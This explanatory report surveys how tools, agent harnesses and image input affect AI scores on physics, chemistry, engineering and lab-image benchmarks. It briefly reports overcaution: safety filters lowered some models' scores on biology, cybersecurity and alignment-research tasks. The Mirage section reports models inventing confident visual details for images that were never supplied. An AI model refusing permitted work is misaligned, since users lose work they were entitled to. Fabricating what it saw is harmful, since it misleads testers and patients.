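| Kimi K2.6 | No agent harness | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | physics-intern | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No agent harness | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics-intern | 31.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No agent harness | 35.7 |

GPT-5 solved an average of 4 of the 70 challenges without tools, about 7 with a code interpreter, and about 9 with web search as well. Most of the gain came from running code, which makes sense because the problems often need numerical work. Web search also made the runs much longer. With both tools, GPT-5 used about ten times as many tokens as other reasoning models, mainly because the text of web pages counted towards its input.

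The gains in the middle rows are larger but harder to attribute. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes an agent framework that organises a model's work on a physics problem. The framework almost tripled the score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, but it also changes how a model divides up and continues its work, so the gain reflects more than access to a tool. Hugging Face also took its baseline scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

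Newer models have since passed these results without a harness. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro with the framework. In CritPt v2, a revised version of the test, every model gets a code-execution tool in a sandbox with no internet access. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm allows no tools on HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both tests count toward the same overall index of model ability, so the index combines scores achieved with and without tools.

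The audit by Ansari and colleagues suggests that the older CritPt scores were much too low. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol across all 70 challenges. The team had experts derive their own solutions to 56 of them, and the model scored 82.6% on those 56 with the wording unchanged. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were evaluated.

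In their runs, GPT-5.6-Sol also had tools and worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, whereas Artificial Analysis used no harness. The jump from 32.3% to 82.6% therefore reflects both better grading and the effect of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no tools in either test, gives a rough idea of how much they mattered. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the 54 challenges that remained after repairs. Changes unrelated to tools tripled its score, so they probably explain much of GPT-5.6-Sol's jump as well.

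Ansari and colleagues applied GPT-based agent harnesses to several open problems in theoretical physics. Similar harnesses had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but even with tools and a harness, the agents didn't fully solve any of the physics problems.

### Where tools add little

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with and without tools on several subjects at three levels of reasoning effort, so the results help show when tools matter. Each cell gives the score without tools first.

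| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 → 72.9 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 92.5 → 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 → 68.1 | 73.1 → 73.5 | 80.1 → 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 → 9.1 | 8.6 → 11.3 | 14.9 → 19.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1595 → 1653 | 2205 → 2365 | 2463 → 2622 |

On AIME, tools added 22.5 points at low reasoning effort but only 5.4 at high effort. Reasoning partly substitutes for tools here, because a model that reasons at length can work through calculations it would otherwise hand to Python. At high effort the model was also already close to a perfect score, so tools had little room to raise it.

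On GPQA Diamond, tools added at most one point, and the gain at high effort amounts to fewer than two of the test's 198 questions. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from outside the field score 34% with web access, while experts score 65%. If search does little to help people on these questions, it may also do little to help models.

Other physics tests leave hardly any room for tools to raise scores. After correcting three sets of problems drawn from textbooks, examinations and competitions, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 90% and 95% on each set without tools. Before the correction, it scored 26.5% on one of the sets, PHYBench. The automatic grader had often rejected correct answers because they were written in a different form from the reference answer. For example, it gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6)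 because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. On a test graded like this, a tool could raise or lower the score just by changing the form of the model's answers.

A tool can also lower a model's score. At low reasoning effort, the smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from a Codeforces rating of 1366 to 1251 when it could use a terminal (a program for typing commands to a computer). At high effort, the same tool raised its rating from 2230 to 2516. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a player rated 2516 would beat one rated 2230 about 84% of the time. OpenAI gives no reason for the fall, but a small model allowed only brief reasoning may use up too much of it operating the terminal.

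Extra information can also mislead. In one physics question from Humanity's Last Exam, three of GPT-5.6-Sol's four attempts took a minus sign from a paper on a related but different quantity. The sign was correct in the paper but did not apply to the question.

Training a model to use a tool can matter as much as giving it the tool. On 37 reasoning and planning tasks, GPT-4o averaged 58.6% using text alone and 70.9% with a code interpreter. A much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, went from 44.1% to 72.4% after researchers trained it to combine written reasoning with code. That 28-point gain includes the effect of the training, so it does not measure how much the interpreter alone would add.

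### Chemistry tools and the problem of grading

Two systems from 2023 first showed what a language model could do with specialised chemistry software. One was *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), which connected GPT-4 to 18 tools. Some were general, such as web search and a Python interpreter. Others were specific to chemistry and converted compound names into machine-readable structures, predicted reaction products, planned syntheses, or checked for safety hazards and existing patents.

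The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4 with the tools (ChemCrow) and without them. Expert chemists graded the answers on whether the chemistry was correct, how good the reasoning was and whether the task was completed. Another copy of GPT-4 graded them separately, in the role of a teacher marking students' work. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, but the GPT-4 grader preferred those produced without tools.

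The likely reason is that GPT-4 without tools wrote fluent answers that looked complete but contained chemical errors, and the automated grader lacked the knowledge to catch what the chemists noticed. Without tools, GPT-4 did best on tasks it could answer from memory, such as describing how to make a common drug. A tester relying on the automated grader would have concluded that the tools made the model worse. The human evaluation was also limited, because only a small group of experts took part.

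Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described the second system, Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 tools to search the web and technical manuals, run code and use laboratory equipment, including the liquid-handling robot mentioned in the previous section. In one experiment, they isolated the value of web search by asking several models, some with search and some without, to plan the synthesis of seven well-known compounds. People scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest acceptable score.

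GPT-4 with search received the top score in every trial for four of the compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. It was the only system to produce an acceptable plan for ibuprofen. It scored lower than some other models on two very common substances, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Search was most useful where the model lacked knowledge of its own, and Boiko and colleagues suggest that these two compounds are so widely discussed that a model may do well on them from memory.

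Later systems have moved from planning syntheses to running scientific simulations. *El Agente* (2025) describes an agent that sets up and runs quantum-chemistry calculations from requests in ordinary language. On a set of university-level exercises, it completed more than 87% of the work on average. *DREAMS* (2025) describes a similar agent for materials, which calculated the spacing of atoms in a range of crystals with an average error below 1% compared with human specialists' results. A language model alone might reproduce a published value for a familiar crystal, but it could not run the simulation needed to calculate the value for a new one. Both results reflect the model and software together, and neither shows how much worse the model would do with simpler tools.

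Particle physicists have begun to build tests that make that comparison easier. *HEPTABench* (2026) uses separate software to select and configure the tools available to a model, and gives each set of tools a version number. Testers can then change only the tools and keep the task the same.

### Simulators, solvers and circuit design

Engineering tasks suit this kind of test because software can often check a design. In chip design, for example, engineers describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog. A compiler reports errors in the code, and a simulator checks whether the circuit behaves as intended.

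In *Can EDA Tool Feedback Improve Verilog Generation by LLMs?* (2024), Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues tested four commercial models with and without this feedback from the compiler and simulator. The feedback consistently improved results for only one model, GPT-4o. In the best case, it produced 5.8% more successful designs than the best result without feedback, at a 34.2% lower cost, so the gain did not come from spending more on computing. The other three models may not have reliably benefited because they could seldom repair the errors that the tools found.

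The feedback was also unusually informative, because the simulator could show how a circuit's output differed from the correct output. This requires a good test, which an engineer or the model would have to write first for a new design.

*AnalogCoder* (2024) reports a system that successfully designed 20 analog circuits, five more than GPT-4o with ordinary prompting. The system used simulator feedback, specialised prompts and a library of circuits it had already designed, so the five extra circuits don't show the effect of the simulator alone.

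Engineers often study structures and machines with finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces to calculate quantities such as stress or heat. *FEABench* (2025) tested whether models could operate commercial software of this kind. The best system, which could examine the software's output and revise its work, wrote commands that ran 88% of the time. Commands that run can still describe the wrong beam or apply the wrong load, so the system got the engineering right at most 88% of the time.

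Recent tests cover more demanding work but rarely include a run without tools. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. In November 2026 the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3% overall. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. It is unclear from the overall scores whether a better simulator or a better model would help more.

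Many science and engineering tasks consist of operating software, so a run without tools would mean little. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 research workflows that a model must complete in a terminal. OpenAI reports scores of 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. A model without a terminal would score close to zero, so almost the whole score counts as the gain from tools. That gain roughly tripled between the two OpenAI models, even though both had a terminal.

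### The harness can matter more than the tool

GDP.pdf is a test of 100 tasks based on long professional documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 fully passed 29.8% of them in the standard test, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. If the third setup differed from the second only by adding Python, the harness added about 43 points and Python about 15.

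An even larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirms in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The *Standard* harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but between requests the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets long, it condenses the earlier parts instead of dropping them. The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model can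 reuse, and neither gives it a code interpreter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort and more than 80 at low effort. Extra computing cannot explain the gap, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses. The gap probably arose because, under the Standard harness, Astra had to work out again whatever it had failed to write down.

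ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what the model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which has a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that searched for a path through a maze and predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of model and tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or notepad.

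OpenAI's announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings to match real use more closely. The footnote mentions no such change for the other models. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, still far above both. The new model was a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would also attribute to it the 37-point difference between Astra's scores with the two harnesses.

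## How much does image input add on science and engineering tasks?

On physics problems that depend on a diagram, image input raised the scores of the main commercial models of 2025 by 7 to 17 percentage points compared with the question text alone. For most of these models, a written description of the diagram produced at least half that gain. On laboratory images, the best models of 2026 answer about a quarter of questions correctly by looking alone, and more than twice as many when they can also run code to enlarge and measure the picture. But scores on many image benchmarks overstate how well models can read images, because the models answer a large share of the questions correctly with the images removed.

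### One question in three versions

A tester can measure what an image contributes by giving a model the same question with the image, with a written description instead, and with neither. The difference between the first and last scores is the total gain from the image. The score with the description shows how much of that gain a text-only model could get if a person or program described the image for it.

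*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 physics questions, ranging from middle-school exercises to doctoral qualifying exams. Physicists judged that 75% of the questions could not be solved without the image, for example because only the diagram showed how a circuit was connected. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the descriptions. The questions had no answer options, so lucky guesses were rare. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions that needed their images.

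| Model | Image | Description | Neither | Gain from image | Gain from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| o4-mini | 46.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.9 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

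Adding the image multiplied the scores of four of the six models by 1.5 to 1.7, so the stronger models among those four gained more points, as in the ten-step task. The smallest model's score did not improve.

When o4-mini worked from its own descriptions instead of the images, it scored 6 points lower, so the descriptions had left out or misstated information it could use when it saw the diagram. More careful descriptions would probably have narrowed that gap.

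Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 32% of these questions without the image. Some of the labels may be wrong, and a model may also assume the usual arrangement of a familiar textbook problem or remember the problem itself. Whatever the reason, adding the image cannot raise a model's score on questions it already solves without it.

Reasoning ability often mattered more than image input. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, scored 42.2% on the full set of questions using descriptions of the images, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.6% with the images themselves.

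On the remaining quarter of the questions, the text contained everything needed, and most models did about as well without the image. GPT-4.1 scored 53.6% with it and 54.2% without. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, falling from 53.8% to 23.6% without the image. Missing information can't explain this 30-point fall, since the text was complete. Perhaps the model often declined to answer because the question mentioned a figure it had not received. If so, part of its apparent gain from images on the other questions also comes from its declining to answer without them.

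### Newer models on harder physics questions

In *OmniPhys*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent gains. They collected 15,246 physics questions from Chinese schools and universities and ran the three-way comparison on the hardest tenth, selected mainly by how often five leading models had failed. On short-answer and multiple-choice questions, a model got credit only if both its answer and its reasoning were fully correct.

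| Model | Image | Description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.8 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.9 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 10 points from the image and almost nothing from the description, while GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V scored higher with no image. Chen and colleagues suggest that the image distracts some models.

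The way Chen and colleagues chose the questions offers another explanation. If a tester picks questions that a model has just failed with the image, the selection itself lowers the model's score with the image. Without the image, the model gets a fresh attempt at each question and will succeed at a few by luck. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V are among the five models for which Chen and colleagues report how far scores fell on the hard subset, so they probably helped to select it. GPT-5.2 got 39.4% of the full collection fully right with images, so it can probably use diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the five, so its measured gain of 10 points from images may be too low.

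### When the text says everything

*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares images with complete descriptions, whereas its predecessor, SeePhys, used descriptions written by a model. Annotators rewrote each of 1,000 physics problems in four versions with the same answer. The first gives everything in words. The second moves the layout, such as which components of a circuit are connected, into a diagram. The third also moves the values and labels into the diagram, and the fourth puts the whole problem into a single picture, with its text in handwriting.

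| Solver | All in words | Layout in diagram | Layout and values in diagram | One picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 |

The models did worse as more of the problem was moved into the image, while the 100 Chinese students who took a subset of the test did slightly better with a diagram. Moving the values and labels into the image caused the largest average drop, 7.4 points. Models usually recognised what kind of system a diagram showed, but were less reliable at reading a number and matching it to the right part.

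The two tests are consistent because an image is better than an incomplete description and worse than a complete one. The gain from image input therefore depends on who would otherwise describe the picture. A physicist who can state every value and connection loses little by using a text-only model, and may even do better. Someone who doesn't know which features matter may leave out the decisive one, so they gain most from uploading a photograph.

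Xiang and colleagues also looked only at problems a model had solved in words, and counted how many it still solved when given each problem as a single picture. GPT-5.4 still solved 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. They attribute the other failures to the picture, but models also vary from one attempt to the next. Gemini solved 142 of its 200 problems in words. In picture form, it failed 32 of those but solved 23 others that it had failed in words, so much of its loss may be ordinary variation. Of GPT-5.4's 800 problems, it solved about 190 only in words and about 75 only as pictures, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

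Xiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on physics problems that needed their images, then repeated the training with every image replaced by a black rectangle. The model's score on the all-in-picture version rose from 6.4% to 10.8% after normal training and to 13.0% after training on black rectangles. In both cases the model had become better at physics or at answering questions in that style, and the gap between its scores on problems given in words and in pictures grew. A higher score on an image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new model interprets images better than the old one.

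### Gels, microscope images and other laboratory pictures

Laboratory images are often messier than textbook diagrams. VIALS, a test that Lau and colleagues published in August 2026, has 161 tasks on images of the kinds life scientists work with. These include stained gels that separate proteins by size, photographs of cells to be counted, maps of circular DNA molecules, and plots from flow cytometry, a method that measures cells one at a time as they pass a laser. Answers are short and free-form, and each model attempted every task three times.

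GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 26.5% each. No model answered more than 17% of the tasks correctly on all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's best category was evolutionary trees, at 43.5%, while no model exceeded 21.7% on counting cells and similar objects. The models' confidence ratings were also unreliable. Of the answers they rated as likely or very likely to be correct, at most 30% were.

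Lau and colleagues report that 83% to 93% of each model's errors came from reading the image, such as miscounting, picking the wrong value or missing a visible feature. Errors in the later calculation or in applying a scientific principle were much rarer. This classification is shaky because another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the errors without seeing the images, using only the question, the correct answer and the failed attempt. Its instructions also defined a miscount as not knowing which objects the assay's rules include, so the "reading" categories mix errors in perceiving the image with poor knowledge of what to look for.

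VIALS describes its tasks as straightforward for scientists in the relevant field but includes no human score. At least one other expert answered each task independently, taking 16 minutes on average, including a written justification. A task stayed in the test only if the experts' answers matched or the experts agreed after further review. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how often a scientist working alone would be right. The authors work for Handshake AI, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers and recruited the test's 31 contributors from its own network. The company benefits commercially if models appear to lack skills that its experts have.

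Image input alone could have added at most about 26.5 percentage points for these models, since their scores without the images could not be below zero. VIALS has no run without images, so the actual gain was not measured. A comparison between looking at an image and working on it is more informative. Lau and colleagues gave the same models a computer without internet access, on which they could use code to crop, enlarge and measure the picture.

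| Model | Harness | Image only | Image and code | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5 | 49.1 | 40 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5 | 40.4 | 11 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10 times |

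These gains are much larger than the gains from tools on most of the written science tests. They also show that the models already had much of the biological knowledge the tasks required, because the tools supplied none. A model that cannot tell from the image which of two bands is darker can use code to measure the brightness of both. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 looked slightly weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol when all three worked without code, but solved far more tasks than it did when all three had code.

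Some of the increase may come from the extra computation, as with web search on Humanity's Last Exam. But GLM-4.6V used ten times as many tokens and got worse, so extra computation is not enough by itself. All the models in this experiment had image input, so the results don't separate the value of seeing the picture from that of measuring it with a program. Testing a text-only model with the same tools would help, because an image file is a grid of numbers, and a program can count dark spots in it for a model that cannot see them.

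### Virology tests and a text-only model

Developers often use virology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and many include an image.

OpenAI ran 350 of these questions on its gpt-oss models under the heading "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". All the models tested scored above the human expert average of 40%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. The gpt-oss models accept only text, but the model card doesn't explain whether OpenAI left out the images, replaced them with descriptions or used only questions without images.

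If OpenAI removed the images and changed nothing else, the models passed the human average on questions that were supposed to require images, so the text must often have been enough. If it used descriptions, someone else had already interpreted the images for the models. If it used only text questions, we can't learn anything about images from the result, and the 40% may not be the right comparison, because experts could have done better or worse on those questions than on the full set. In all three cases, a model without image input scored above the human average on a test labelled multimodal. But OpenAI notes elsewhere in the card that a text-only design limits the model's use in laboratory work that requires vision.

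Other developers have been clearer about which questions they used. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested an open model built for programming on the 101 text-only questions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The model did about as well as the human experts and no better than other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the July 2026 version of the test, which has 107 text-only questions and 172 that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part. The report ranks Beam among the best models on that part but warns that the result does not apply to the whole test.

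The 21.1% and OpenAI's 40% come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that experts got worse or that one test is twice as hard. The more important fact is that a developer that tests only the text questions skips 172 of the benchmark's 279 questions (62%), including every question for which image input should matter most. None of these three reports gives one model's score on the image questions with and without the images, which is the comparison an assessor would need. Answering such questions correctly also falls some way short of succeeding at laboratory work.

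### Circuits, technical drawings and CAD

Engineers' diagrams resemble those in the physics tests. In SeePhys, removing the image lowered o4-mini's score most on circuit diagrams, wave motion and graphs on coordinate axes. Much of the information in a circuit problem is in the connections, which the text seldom repeats. In SeePhys Pro, moving the layout into the diagram lowered the average model's score by 3.0 points, and moving the values lowered it by another 7.4. These results suggest that a model reading a technical drawing may recognise an amplifier or a bracket correctly but assign a resistance or a dimension to the wrong part.

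Image input tends to matter less in engineering than in laboratory biology because an exact text version of an engineering drawing often exists. A circuit can be written as a netlist, a list of components and the points they connect, and a part designed with computer-aided design (CAD) software has a file with its precise dimensions. A text-only model given such a file is in the same position as the models that got the physics problem entirely in words. Image input matters more when only a scan, a printed drawing or a photograph of the object is available.

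Images can also help a model check its own designs. In computer-aided design (CAD), a model can write a short program that describes a part, and the software turns it into a three-dimensional shape. The model gets an error message if the program fails to run, but not if the program runs and puts a hole on the wrong face. A model with image input can have the software draw the part from several angles, look at the pictures and revise the program. Extra attempts help on their own, so measuring the gain from images requires a comparison with a system that makes the same number of revisions using only error messages.

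As with other feedback, the gain depends on how well the model spots errors, and evidence from a related task is discouraging. Chen and colleagues asked five image-generating models to complete physics diagrams, for example by drawing a second ray of light through a lens. Three physics graduate students and GPT-5.1 scored the results from 0 to 1. The students gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 an average of 0.27, and GPT-5.1 gave it 0.75. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, the scores were 0.29 and 0.73. The students graded physical correctness, while GPT-5.1 graded whether the drawing followed the instructions, so their scores would differ somewhat even if GPT-5.1 read the drawings accurately. Still, a model that accepts so many wrong drawings would often miss its own mistakes.

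As a rough calculation, if 27 of 100 designs are correct and the checker accepts 75, including all the correct ones, it catches only 25 of the 73 wrong designs. If the model repairs half of those, one round of checking raises the number of correct designs from 27 to about 40. At the same repair rate, a checker that caught every error would raise it to about 64. Software can sometimes find errors better than sight can, since a program can read a hole's diameter directly from the CAD file. Visual checks are most useful for faults that are hard to express as a measurement, such as a handle attached upside down.

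### Do the questions need their images?

The strongest challenge to image benchmarks is that models do well on them without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and asked the questions as if the images were still there. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. Medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable.

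When asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. More than 60% of the time, they confidently described visual details, some as specific as a car's number plate. This is a danger for testers as well as patients. If an image fails to upload during an evaluation, the model may still give a fluent answer that looks like the others, and its score will be counted as performance with images.

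In a more extreme experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading multimodal model and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists. It had learned how the benchmark's questions were written and which answers tended to be right.

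The 70% to 80% figure can include correct guesses. Random guessing on questions with five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that scores 65% with images would keep almost a third of its accuracy by guessing alone. The number of points gained from the images is more informative. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so this gain can be calculated.

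| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 |
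| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 |

Images added at least 16 points in every case, so the models were using them. Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, partly because it scored lower without images, possibly because it declined to answer more often, but it also scored higher with them. On the microscopy and medical tests, images added more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy than it achieved without them, which contradicts a claim in *Mirage* that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

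The objection therefore applies mainly to headline scores. GPT-5.1's 76% on MMMU-Pro is a poor measure of how well it uses images, because it scored 48% without them. The gap between the two scores already excludes what the model can do without images. If anything, the gap understates how much images help on questions that require them, because the average also includes easily guessed questions, where images can hardly improve the score.

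The wording of the prompt in the blind condition also matters. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Two testers could therefore report different gains from images for the same model and questions. A fair report would state which instruction the model received and how often it refused to answer.

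### Filtering questions and keeping them private

Benchmark designers have tried to remove questions that models can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro was an attempt to do this with an older test, but models still answer almost half of it without images. Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter that discards every question that any of the models being compared gets right without the image. This filter removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in the medical benchmark and 77% in the microscopy benchmark.

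Those percentages overstate how many questions are flawed. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so the filter would discard about half of a benchmark with no flawed questions. On the microscopy questions that survived, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the score expected from random guessing. The filter may have kept the questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend the filtered sets only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

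Free-form answers mostly avoid the problem of lucky guesses, and both SeePhys and VIALS use them. Chen and colleagues instead had three text-only models judge whether each OmniPhys question needed its image, and kept only the questions on which all three agreed. Human experts agreed with this method on 89% of a sample. The several versions of each problem in SeePhys Pro take more work to make, but they let researchers directly measure the effect of moving the information, without relying on anyone's judgement of which questions need an image.

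Another weakness is that public questions end up in training data, which benchmark developers can address by keeping questions private. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) presents a biomedical benchmark built from 410 collections of images, leaving out those that developers often use to train medical models. Of the 12,465 questions in its hard set, 3,162 are public and 9,303 are private. A private question can still contain clues to its answer. The fullest version of each MMBU question names the specimen, the imaging method, any stain and the part of the body, which together may leave only a few plausible answers. D'Cunha and colleagues therefore banned disease names from the questions. They also wrote versions with less context, so testers can check how much the wording helps.

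## Do image input and equipment change results in physical work?

Equipment changes what a model can do in the physical world, because a model cannot move anything without a robot or a human helper. Language models connected to cameras and robot arms can now tie knots and spread out T-shirts. How much image input helps a person doing the work by hand is much less clear. No published laboratory trial has isolated the effect of images. In the largest trial of AI help with laboratory work, novices who could send photographs to the leading models of mid-2025 completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

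### Why written tests can miss hands-on skill

A written test can measure whether someone knows what to do when cells in a dish look unhealthy, but not whether they would notice the problem at the bench or could move the cells without contaminating them. Such know-how is called *tacit knowledge*, and people mostly acquire it through practice and demonstration. When announcing a laboratory study, OpenAI (2024) noted that writing down the steps of a measurement is much easier than performing it correctly on real samples.

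Models show a similar gap when they operate the equipment themselves. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents designed and ran experiments on an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Agents that did well on questions about the field were not reliably competent with the instrument.

As with the physics diagrams, a camera could help most when the user doesn't know which details to describe. A novice who cannot name a machine can still point a phone at it. Voice helps a person who is wearing gloves and holding an instrument, who cannot easily type but can listen to instructions without looking away from the work.

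Some evidence suggests that models can give useful advice about problems shown in photographs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes questions that combine text with images of problems novices meet in a laboratory, such as a contaminated dish or a confusing instrument reading. In mid-2025, models outscored experts on these questions for the first time. But good advice must also reach someone who can act on it, which the questions don't test.

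Many scientists are wary of using AI for lab work. The lab and field scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) most often cited the consequences of mistakes. One neuroscientist's team spent six months acquiring and training rodents and three months building devices by hand before it could collect data. A wrong answer from an AI could set that team back most of a year, whereas a programmer might lose only a minute.

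### The OpenAI and Los Alamos study

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a study of how GPT-4o's vision and voice could help people in a laboratory. According to OpenAI, novices and experts would carry out and troubleshoot standard, safe tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved accuracy and the share of tasks completed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts in its own announcement. It explained that earlier tests of GPT-4 had found a mild uplift in providing information relevant to biological threats, but had used written tasks and a text-only model.

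Neither organisation appears to have published results for the study as announced. The closest is a pilot that four Los Alamos researchers reported in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The paper doesn't identify the pilot as the announced study, but one of the four had spoken for the laboratory in the 2024 announcements, and OpenAI provided the models. The pilot included no experts, and its final comparison used OpenAI's o1 through typed prompts, without GPT-4o's camera or voice.

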